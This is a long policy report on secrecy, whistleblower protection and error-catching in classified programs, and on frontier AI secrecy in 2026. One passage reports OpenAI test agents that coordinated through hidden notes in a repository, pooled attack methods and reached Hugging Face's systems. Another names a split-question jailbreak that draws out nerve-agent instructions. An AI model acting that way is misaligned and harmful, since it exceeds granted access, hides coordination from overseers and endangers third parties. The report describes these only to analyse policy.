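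Members of both parties distrust these offices. In 2019 Inspector General Michael Atkinson judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting intelligence director withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, and it led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump fired Atkinson in 2020. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* accuses Atkinson of putting politics above the truth.

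Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, told Reuters that analysts now hesitate to write about controversial subjects. He plans to investigate what he calls retaliatory firings (The Straits Times, *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies*, 2026). Himes is a political opponent of the administration, but he also cited an official survey in which intelligence staff reported political pressure in 2025. Wagner reported in September that the administration was also considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements (*Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, 2026).

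### Thomas Drake and Trailblazer

Thomas Drake used the official channel before any of the protections against reprisal existed. In the early 2000s the NSA was paying contractors to build Trailblazer, a system for finding useful intelligence in the growing volume of digital messages. A few of the agency's engineers had built a much cheaper prototype called ThinThread, which they said did the job better and protected Americans' privacy. In September 2002 three recently retired members of that group and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that Trailblazer was wasting money. Drake, a senior NSA executive, became an important witness.

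The inspector general's audit, finished in December 2004, largely supported them. It concluded that the NSA might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost much more. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by most press accounts. These outcomes support the criticism of Trailblazer, but the claims for ThinThread are less certain because the NSA never ran it at full scale, and the agency's director, Michael Hayden, thought it could not handle the volume of data.

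By then Drake had started talking to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. He said he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his house in November 2007, and in April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten offences that carried up to 35 years in prison. Five of the charges, under the Espionage Act, were for keeping classified documents at home, and none was for giving them to the reporter. Drake said he had gathered some of his papers for the inspector general.

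The case collapsed in June 2011, days before the trial. J. William Leonard, a former head of ISOO, the office that oversees classification, had been ready to testify that one of the five documents, which congratulated NSA staff on a success, should never have been classified. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation. The judge called the government's slow handling of the case "unconscionable". By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

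Trailblazer probably failed because of bad management rather than secrecy. An unclassified FBI case-management system failed too, and the bureau abandoned it in 2005 after spending about $170 million. But the Justice Department's inspector general published his findings on that failure the same year, while the public didn't get the Trailblazer audit until 2011, and then only in a heavily censored copy. Other NSA staff also learned from Drake's prosecution that cooperating with an inspector general might not protect them.

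### Nira Schwartz, Theodore Postol and the decoys

Unlike Drake, who had an audit that mostly supported him, Nira Schwartz never got a full technical examination of her claims. In 1995 she joined TRW, a defence contractor writing software for an American missile interceptor. The interceptor was supposed to hit a nuclear warhead in space, where lightweight balloons can fly alongside the warhead as decoys because there is no air to slow them. From far away, the interceptor's infrared sensor detected each object only as a point of light. To distinguish the warhead from the decoys, TRW's software compared each point's changes in brightness with the patterns engineers expected from each type of object.

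Schwartz said her tests showed that the software often failed to pick out the warhead and that TRW had misrepresented its performance. TRW fired her in 1996, and she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets citizens sue companies for defrauding the government. The company denied the allegation, and the Justice Department declined to join her case.

In June 1997 the sensor flew past a mock warhead and a group of decoys in a test designed only to collect data. The contractors described its performance as excellent. A panel of scientists working for the Pentagon reviewed the software and found it well designed, though liable to fail if a real attack looked different from what the designers expected.

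Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the panel's report and data from Schwartz. He had used news footage to dispute the Army's claims about its Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the flight data showed the sensor could not tell warheads from decoys, and that the analysts had hidden this by leaving out inconvenient data. The Pentagon then classified his letter, although he had based it on documents he received as unclassified.

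Congress's auditors, reporting on the dispute in 2002, found that the sensor had not cooled properly and had registered objects that were not there, which made the description "excellent" hard to defend. The contractors had disclosed the main problems in later written reports. The auditors also found that the Pentagon's review panel had relied on data TRW had already processed, so it could neither prove nor disprove TRW's claim to have identified the mock warhead. The surveillance court had a similar problem when it relied on the NSA's descriptions of the agency's own computers.

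Classification then blocked two further attempts to settle the matter. Schwartz's lawsuit ended after the government argued that a trial would expose state secrets. Postol accused two of the panel's members of misconduct. Both worked at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the government. A professor who examined the accusation for MIT recommended a full investigation in 2002, but the Missile Defense Agency refused access to the classified data, and MIT said in December 2004 that it could not proceed. Under a 2006 compromise, an Air Force research official and a retired defence executive took on the inquiry, more than eight years after the flight.

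Schwartz and Postol were right that the test had gone worse than its first descriptions suggested. Nobody has publicly established that TRW committed fraud, or that no software could have worked with a functioning sensor. The Pentagon had chosen another company's interceptor in 1998, so it could reply that TRW's software no longer mattered. Postol answered that the same physics would limit any infrared sensor. An independent team with clearances and the raw data could have tested much of this in months.

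### Vil Mirzayanov and Novichok

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, worked at the Moscow institute that developed nerve agents for the Soviet Union. His job included checking that foreign spies could not learn about the institute's work from chemical traces in the air and water. He found traces outside the institute at levels he considered dangerous to people nearby, but his superiors did not act on his reports.

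In September 1992 Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a new kind of nerve agent and that work on it had continued while Russia negotiated a treaty banning chemical weapons. The agents became known as Novichok, Russian for "newcomer". Mirzayanov did not publish the agents' formulas at that time.

The security service arrested him in October 1992 for disclosing state secrets, and he was tried in closed court in early 1994. The lists of what counted as secret were unpublished, an extreme example of the hidden regulation that Moynihan criticised. Foreign scientists and governments protested, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994 for lack of evidence of a crime.

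His central claim was correct. In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The international body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. A woman died that summer after handling a discarded bottle of Novichok. His warning about contamination around the institute is harder to check, because no independent survey from the time is public.

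Governments were slow to act on Mirzayanov's disclosures. The treaty's members did not add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals until November 2019, 27 years after the article. By 2009 he had published the agents' structures in a memoir, and the US State Department was telling its diplomats to avoid discussing the book, according to a leaked cable. Publicity had exposed the danger, but governments still had to agree on how to correct it, and some feared that discussing the chemicals would help others make them.

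### Staff at AI companies

Most AI developers are private companies, so their employees usually face contracts and trade-secret law instead of the Espionage Act. In 2024, departing OpenAI employees learned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

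In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise the company over risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If that failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without reprisal. They accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

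California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects certain employees at AI developers who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to any employee who uses it. The law separately requires large developers to report serious safety incidents.

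Critics of California's AI law think it covers too few people and dangers. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an engineer who expects a fault to kill ten people would not qualify on those deaths alone. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so the law would help less if a federal agency took over the work.

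The European Union opened an anonymous channel for reporting to its AI Office in November 2025, and since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects current staff, former employees and contractors. It also allows public disclosure in some cases, such as when someone reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But it leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes. An engineer in San Francisco could write to the AI Office, but European law would give her little help if her American employer fired her for it.

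In May 2025 U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from a security test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Under existing law, an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection. They consider the bill the strongest proposal so far but still see gaps in it.

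The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill. By June 2026 the bill had six cosponsors but had not advanced since its referral to another committee (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the defence bill passed by the House with a version approved by a Senate committee, so the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final text.

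### One fault under two kinds of secrecy

Suppose an engineer in California whose job is to assess catastrophic risks discovers that a model will give working instructions for a nerve agent if a user splits the request into harmless-looking questions. Her manager wants to release the model anyway. The table compares her position if the details are a trade secret with her position if they are classified and she works on an intelligence agency contract.

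| Whom she tells | Trade secret | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Allowed | Allowed if the manager has access |
| The company's board | Allowed through the internal channel | Only directors with a clearance and a need to know |
| Her own lawyer | Protected if she is reporting a suspected crime or other violation | Unclassified facts only, unless the government gives the lawyer access |
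| California's attorney general | Protected by SB 53 | Not allowed |
| An inspector general | Allowed, but may have no authority over the company | Allowed, and the main official route |
| Congress | Probably allowed in confidence, with uncertain protection | The intelligence committees, by the 1998 process |
| An outside chemist or AI researcher | Needs the company's permission | A crime unless that person has access |
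| A newspaper | Risks dismissal and a lawsuit | A crime, with up to ten years in prison for each count |

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It may not protect an employee who reports that releasing an AI model would be dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap for employees who work on catastrophic risk, if the danger is large enough. A colleague who found the same fault while making the model faster might not have that protection.

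Classification changes the penalty and the quality of the advice the insider can get. Under trade-secret rules, a state official could hire a chemist under a confidentiality agreement to check whether the instructions work. In the classified case, the inspector general can also bring in experts, but each needs a clearance and access. If the inspector general has no one who understands AI models, the insider's report may be lawful and still do no good. The insider also cannot warn another developer whose model might have the same weakness.

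A different law would cover her if the contract were with an ordinary military department. It protects defence contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to an inspector general or a member of Congress, but gives them no extra right to disclose classified information. She would need to know which agency was paying for the work to tell which law applied, and in a compartmented program she might not know.

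### The case for limits

Governments have good reasons to restrict whom she may tell. If she published the sequence of questions, anyone could use it before the company fixed the model. The TETRA researchers waited 19 months before announcing the radio weaknesses they had found, and the case for restricting disclosure is stronger when the danger involves nerve agents.

A large staff also makes mistaken leaks more likely. Suppose 200 people know about a hazard, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that publishing the details would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The calculation is the same as in the reviewer model, where one person out of many is enough to catch an error. Real employees talk to one another and fear punishment,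 so the true figure should be lower.

A complainant may also be wrong because she has seen only part of the program. The model's developer might have added a filter she has never heard of, or decided to release the model only to a few vetted laboratories. Schwartz worked at TRW for about six months and could not see everything the Pentagon knew about the interceptor. But compartments prevent insiders from seeing the whole program, so it would be unfair to require that they see it all before anyone takes their complaints seriously. The inspector general can examine the rest of the program if he has real access to it.

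In his first article, Mirzayanov told the public that the new agents existed but withheld the formulas. An engineer can often limit the danger of disclosure in the same way, by naming the kind of harm without giving the method. But someone has to reproduce the fault to check whether she is right, and that person needs the questions she typed.

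## Which secret programs caught their errors, and how?

Secrecy does not always prevent programs from correcting errors. When an engineer has to take a danger to an inspector general, the program's ordinary checks have usually failed. But in some secret programs those checks worked, and staff found and fixed serious faults as part of their normal jobs. Several of these programs had an advantage that others lacked, because a test or launch soon revealed their errors.

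### Reactors at sea

Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactors that drive the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Hyman Rickover founded the program in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. Most of its technical requirements are classified, and the law exempts it from review by the civilian nuclear regulator, the NRC. Both conditions could make it harder for the program to correct its errors.

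The U.S. Navy's reactor program has a good safety record. By the end of 2024, its reactors had run for more than 7,600 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor) (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). The program had never had a reactor accident when NASA (2003) studied its methods, and no accident has become public since. But the record alone is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. American commercial reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one accident that melted much of a core, at Three Mile Island. If naval reactors carried the same risk, they would still have had about a one in five chance of avoiding such an accident over 7,600 reactor-years.

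We can learn more from how the program handles small faults. A submarine's reactor crew answers to its captain, but once a year a board of examiners comes aboard for two or three days. The examiners set written tests, read the engineering records and watch the crew practise for emergencies. They report both to the captain's superiors and directly to Naval Reactors headquarters, so the captain cannot soften the result. Headquarters also keeps its own staff at shipyards and laboratories. The shipyard staff watch work on any shift, usually unannounced, and can stop an unsafe operation.

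Like wartime Los Alamos, the program keeps its secrets from outsiders but lets its own engineers discuss them. Crews must report whenever equipment or people do not perform as expected. Headquarters engineers review each report and the proposed remedy, and other parts of the program receive a copy so that they can check for the same fault. Congress's auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from the program's land-based reactors, and most of those concerned things like blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. An engineer who disagrees with a technical decision and cannot settle it with colleagues writes a dissent, which goes to the director with the proposal.

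The program collects reports of trivial faults on the theory that they lead to serious ones, but serious accidents can also happen where minor ones are rare. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City, where managers had mistaken a low rate of minor injuries for proof that the plant was safe. The Navy's reports should give better warning because they mostly concern the reactor and its operators rather than slips and falls, but a design error that causes no small faults first could still go unreported.

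Reporting systems can also miss errors when logs are falsified. In 2007, a routine examination found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water for more than a month and forged the records.

Outsiders have occasionally checked the program too. The NRC and its advisory committee review classified safety analyses for new designs, at the Navy's request. In 1989, after allegations of unsafe conditions at a laboratory in New York, a House subcommittee asked for a wider investigation. GAO (1991) sent a nuclear engineer to study the reactor designs, took its own air samples and invited more than 4,000 workers to talk to its staff outside working hours. It found no basis for the allegations. It also questioned the classification of 11 documents, and Naval Reactors agreed that six contained nothing classified. None of the 11 hid a hazard, and one was about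 a mild electric shock from a vending machine. Still, GAO thought secrecy had made the public more suspicious of the program.

Much of this success has little to do with how the program handles secrets. The director serves for eight years and personally interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor. The main contractors earn no bonuses, which removes one reason to hide a delay. The program has also worked on one kind of machine for more than 75 years, with steady support from Congress.

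### The loss of the Thresher

The Navy's rules for the rest of the submarine came from the loss of the Thresher, which sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water caused short circuits, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the pipes.

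The Navy had evidence of bad joints before the submarine sailed. Shipyard workers had used ultrasound, then a new technique, to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, which was as many as they could test without delaying the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. Haste explains this failure better than secrecy does, because the Navy knew about the fault and did not hold the submarine back to look for the other bad joints.

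The cause remains uncertain. Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustics analyst who testified to the inquiry, later argued that underwater recordings fit an electrical failure better than a burst pipe. The Navy kept most of the inquiry's records secret until 2020, when it began releasing them after a retired submarine captain sued.

Within two months of the Thresher's sinking, the Navy created a program called SUBSAFE to keep water out of submarines and to make sure they can surface if it gets in. The rules cover every part needed for either purpose, so the Navy did not have to know exactly what had sunk the Thresher to write them. Workers sign for their work, and the Navy keeps the test results for the life of the submarine. It will not certify even good work if the records are missing.

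SUBSAFE also divides authority among three offices. One sets technical standards, another manages cost and schedule, and the third audits the work. A manager who is running late therefore cannot waive a standard alone. The official who certifies a submarine for sea must first hear any dissent.

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then the Navy has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968. It was not SUBSAFE-certified, and NAVSEA, the command that runs the program, says the cause of its sinking is unknown. The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines had already become safer. Only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War, about one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have lost around ten more by 2026. In 2005 the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing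 one sailor, but it surfaced and returned to port. Better navigation and training must account for some of the improvement.

Success also made staff careless. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had already set up a separate safety and audit office in 1985, and its audits helped reveal the problem before another submarine sank.

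Audits did not catch everything. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered about half of the foundry's castings for the Navy and affected 30 submarines. A laboratory employee noticed altered test cards in 2017, and the Navy then spent 50,000 engineering hours assessing the risk. The fraud went undetected mainly because one person controlled the results and the steel did not fail in a way that would have exposed her, and state secrecy had little to do with it.

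### Corona's failed launches

The builders of the Corona spy satellite had much less room for false confidence. In 1958 the CIA and the Air Force began work on a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and return the film to Earth in a capsule. They told the public that the flights, called Discoverer, were scientific.

None of the first 12 Discoverer flights came close to full success, according to *Lockheed WS-117L*, a technical history. Rockets exploded, cameras failed and capsules disappeared. One capsule came down on the wrong side of the planet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* recounts that President Eisenhower and the CIA's director began asking questions, and that after two more failures in August 1959 the managers suspended flights to run tests and make changes.

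The engineers worked through the faults one at a time. The original film became brittle and broke in the vacuum of space, so they switched to film with a polyester base. The small rockets that spun the capsule to steady it sometimes exploded, so the engineers replaced them with cold-gas jets. Discoverer 13 carried measuring instruments instead of a camera, and in August 1960 the Navy recovered its capsule from the Pacific. A week later an aircraft caught Discoverer 14's capsule in mid-air. It contained the first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union.

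Corona was kept secret from outsiders and from nearly all of Congress, but its engineers could tell without outside help when a capsule was missing. Radio signals from each flight helped them work out which part had failed. They launched about every six weeks on average, and a failure cost money but killed nobody. The engineers who worried about nuclear bombs could not learn this way, because the fault they feared would appear only in a rare crash.

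### Scientists with clearances

Some programs instead rely on outside reviewers who are cleared to see the secrets. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has studied technical questions for the US government since 1960. Many of its members hold security clearances, and they do much of the work together over the summer. JASON cannot demand documents or order changes, and it depends on agencies to request and pay for its advice. It is independent largely because it chooses its own members and they usually have jobs elsewhere.

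In 1995 a JASON study led by Sidney Drell, who had chaired the 1990 panel on warhead safety, concluded that the United States could trust its existing nuclear weapons without further test explosions. Days later, President Clinton announced his support for a complete test ban. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' evidence on how plutonium ages and found that most types of warhead core should last at least 100 years. Officials had previously planned on 45 to 60 years. Congress had more reason to trust the laboratories' results because people with no stake in building new cores had checked them.

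Secrecy has also kept useful JASON ideas from other scientists. In 1982, JASON member William Happer proposed using a laser to make sodium atoms high in the atmosphere glow. A telescope could use this artificial star to measure and cancel the blurring caused by air. The military kept the work secret until 1991, although two French astronomers had published the basic idea of a laser star in 1985. WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* reports that the Air Force now uses the technique to photograph passing satellites.

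Officials have twice threatened JASON's independence or funding. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to choose some of JASON's members. JASON refused, lost its contract and found another sponsor in the Pentagon. In 2019 the Pentagon decided to let the new contract lapse. The government's nuclear weapons agency kept the group going for a year, and Congress then directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The Pentagon still requested no money for JASON in the next budget, so the House added $3 million.

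JASON was still operating in 2026, with about 70 members. In March the Pentagon ordered another year of management support for it, through the end of February 2027, at a cost of up to $7 million, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts.

### A safety board with one member

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can investigate safety problems without waiting for an agency to ask. Congress created it in September 1988, amid the revelations about the Savannah River reactors, to review the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants. It should have five members, all experts in nuclear safety. Its staff can inspect the sites, including classified work, and the Board can hold hearings and summon witnesses. The department may reject the Board's formal recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

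The Board found one of the worst hazards at Los Alamos by examining calculations. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the laboratory's plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the radiation dose in the department's guideline. The department removed some of the material and strengthened parts of the building, but slowly. The Board was still assessing the building's safety when it sent the department another report in October 2025 (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

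In May 2018 the department issued an order that limited what its staff and contractors could show the Board, including documents it considered part of its internal deliberations. The Board objected that it could not do its job under the order. Congress responded in December 2019 with a law that strengthened the Board's right to information, and the department revised its order the following year.

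The same law stopped most members from serving after their terms expired, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Presidents and the Senate did not fill the empty seats, and the Board lost its three-member quorum in early 2025. Since October 2025 it has had only one member, Patricia Lee, and it had announced no new one by April 2026. After a year without a quorum, the Board can offer advice but cannot issue formal recommendations that the department must answer, as The Spokesman-Review explained. Those recommendations were its main way of making the department respond. Its engineers still visit the plants, and the Board still has the access it fought for in 2018.

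GAO also found that poor relations among Board members had made the Board less effective in earlier years, so filling the seats would restore its powers but would not guarantee that its reviews would be good.

### Hiding the name instead of the hazard

All these systems depend on people admitting mistakes, and some people will do so only if their names stay secret. An organisation can protect the person who reports a hazard and still publish details of the hazard, as happens in civil aviation.

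On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood the air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

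The US government started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots would not trust the FAA, which can punish them, with reports of their own mistakes. Analysts remove names and other identifying details, then put many of the reports in a public database and warn the industry about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

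People who report a hazard in a classified program often have to identify themselves to officials, while the hazard itself stays secret. An outside office with clearances could instead collect reports, remove the names and send the warnings to everyone who needs them. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation. If only six people know about a component, even an unsigned report about it nearly identifies its author. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

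### Privacy on the factory floor

An experiment by the Harvard researcher Ethan Bernstein, published in 2012, suggests that watching people more closely can lead them to hide useful improvements. He studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China. Students who took jobs on the assembly lines found that workers had invented faster methods but returned to the official ones when managers came by, to avoid explaining themselves.

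Bernstein then put curtains around four randomly chosen production lines out of 32. Workers behind a curtain could see one another, but managers could not easily watch them. Their hourly output of defect-free units rose by 10% to 15% relative to the other lines, and the gain lasted through the five-month experiment. Four lines are a small sample, and the workers may have responded partly to the special attention. The curtains hid the workers' methods from managers, who could still count and test the finished phones.

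The economist Daniel Gross studied a much larger case of enforced secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. Inventors could not disclose their inventions or apply for patents abroad until the orders were lifted, which for nearly all of them happened when the war ended. Gross compared these inventions with similar ones without orders and found that later inventors built less on the secret inventions and that the orders made these inventions harder to turn into products. Companies also moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. But the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government intended.

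Neither study measured safety. Bernstein counted defects that the factory's tests could find, and those tests would miss a shortcut that injures a worker once in ten years. Gross measured later invention, and an inventor who builds on a radar patent may be correcting a dangerous flaw or just adding a feature. Gross's findings make it plausible that outsiders catch fewer errors in secret work because fewer of them study it, but he did not test this. Bernstein's findings suggest that a group may experiment more freely when its superiors cannot watch every step, provided somebody checks the results.

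### Would these methods work without quick feedback?

The successful programs made it hard for the person responsible for a fault to control what others learned about it. The Navy used examiners and audits, and Corona's engineers could study wreckage and radio data. The bodies differed more in their power to act on a fault than in their ability to learn of it.

| Program or body | How it learns of a fault | Can it stop the work? |
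|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Required reports, examiners and its own field staff | Yes |
| SUBSAFE | Tests, records and audits | Yes, by refusing certification |
| Corona | Failed flights and radio data | Yes, as its managers did in 1959 |
| JASON | Studies that agencies request | No |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Inspections and its own analysis | No |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary reports | No |

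The organisations that could stop the work were also doing it or buying it, while the more independent bodies could only advise. Naval Reactors' examiners are independent of a ship's captain but not of the program, and Fort Detrick's safety office was in much the same position. This arrangement is good at catching a crew's mistakes but less likely to catch a mistake that headquarters shares.

Corona probably would not have worked without quick feedback. A later spy satellite program supports this. In 1999 the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys American spy satellites, hired Boeing to build a new generation of them. It cancelled the photographic satellites in 2005, before any had flown, after losing at least $4 billion, according to the New York Times. With no launches for six years, nobody had to admit that the design was in trouble. Slow feedback was not the only cause of the failure,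 since Boeing had little experience with such satellites and its bid was too optimistic.

The Navy's methods also depend on feedback, but less on disasters. An ultrasound test can reveal a bad joint within minutes, and a water sample can show trouble in a reactor long before the fuel is at risk. Without a good measurement, audits can confirm only that people followed the rules. Audits can still catch slower problems, as when SUBSAFE's auditors noticed the complacency of the 1980s without a sinking to prompt them. But the false steel tests lasted for decades because nothing contradicted them.

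Reviewers can sometimes find a hazard without any physical feedback, as the Safety Board did with the earthquake risk at Los Alamos. They then have to persuade managers to spend money preparing for an event that may not happen for centuries, and even a correct calculation is less persuasive than a failed launch.

Engineers can also speed up feedback. To test whether plutonium cores would last a century without waiting that long, the weapons laboratories added a more radioactive form of plutonium to some samples, which made them age about 16 times as fast. The JASON advisory panel could then review measurements instead of relying only on theory. But the laboratories already knew to look for damage from radioactive decay, and engineers cannot design such a test for a process they have not thought of.

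## How secret is frontier AI development in late 2026?

Governments ran or paid for nearly all the secret programs that built bombs, naval reactors and spy satellites. Private companies do most of the work on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), and they largely decide what to reveal. Since June 2026 the US government has added some secrecy, mainly about how it tests these models.

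### Models that only their developers know about

After training a model, a company usually spends weeks or months testing it before release, and its staff may already be using it to write code or run experiments. The model is undisclosed if the company has not told the public that it exists. A company can also disclose a model before releasing it. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. It released a public version with more safeguards in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

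One of the best-documented gaps between training and release is that of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and announced about seven months later, in March 2023. In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. Competition pushes companies to release models sooner, while safety testing and a shortage of chips can delay release. Companies rarely publish when staff start using a model, so outsiders can't say how long the gap usually is now.

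The hidden model's lead in capability depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and perhaps every four months in the most recent data. At those rates, a model six months ahead of the public one could handle tasks about 1.8 or 2.8 times as long.

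An unreleased OpenAI model played a part in the break-in at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents reached during security testing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays an account that two OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference in August. They traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating the model struggled with their assigned tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work.

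In July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than two months after the first notes. Secrecy may not explain all of that delay, because OpenAI first had to notice what its agents were doing and trace it.

### Who inside a company may know

Companies also limit what their own staff can learn. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting". While o1 was in development, staff could discuss the model in shared offices only with colleagues who also had access to the project. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection and put fingerprint locks on some rooms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that his company compartmentalised its most valuable training techniques.

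These rules resemble the government's need-to-know rule, but a manager can change them without asking anyone outside the company. The public does not know how many people are typically allowed into a tent, or whether safety staff can see into every tent.

The companies have good reason to worry that others will copy their work. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. In March 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working for Chinese firms. A rival can also imitate a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the first one's answers. OpenAI tightened its rules after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this.

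### A classified threshold

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

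The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The order's text refers to 30 days before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe this as 30 days before public release. Public release may come considerably later than the release to partners. The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

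The order's wording limits the classified tests to measuring hacking ability. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not have to count as covered, although the unpublished framework may use a broader definition.

The White House explained the order in a social media post quoted by PBS, saying it wanted developers to share their best hacking models so that the government could protect critical infrastructure and its own networks. It said it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would harm free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

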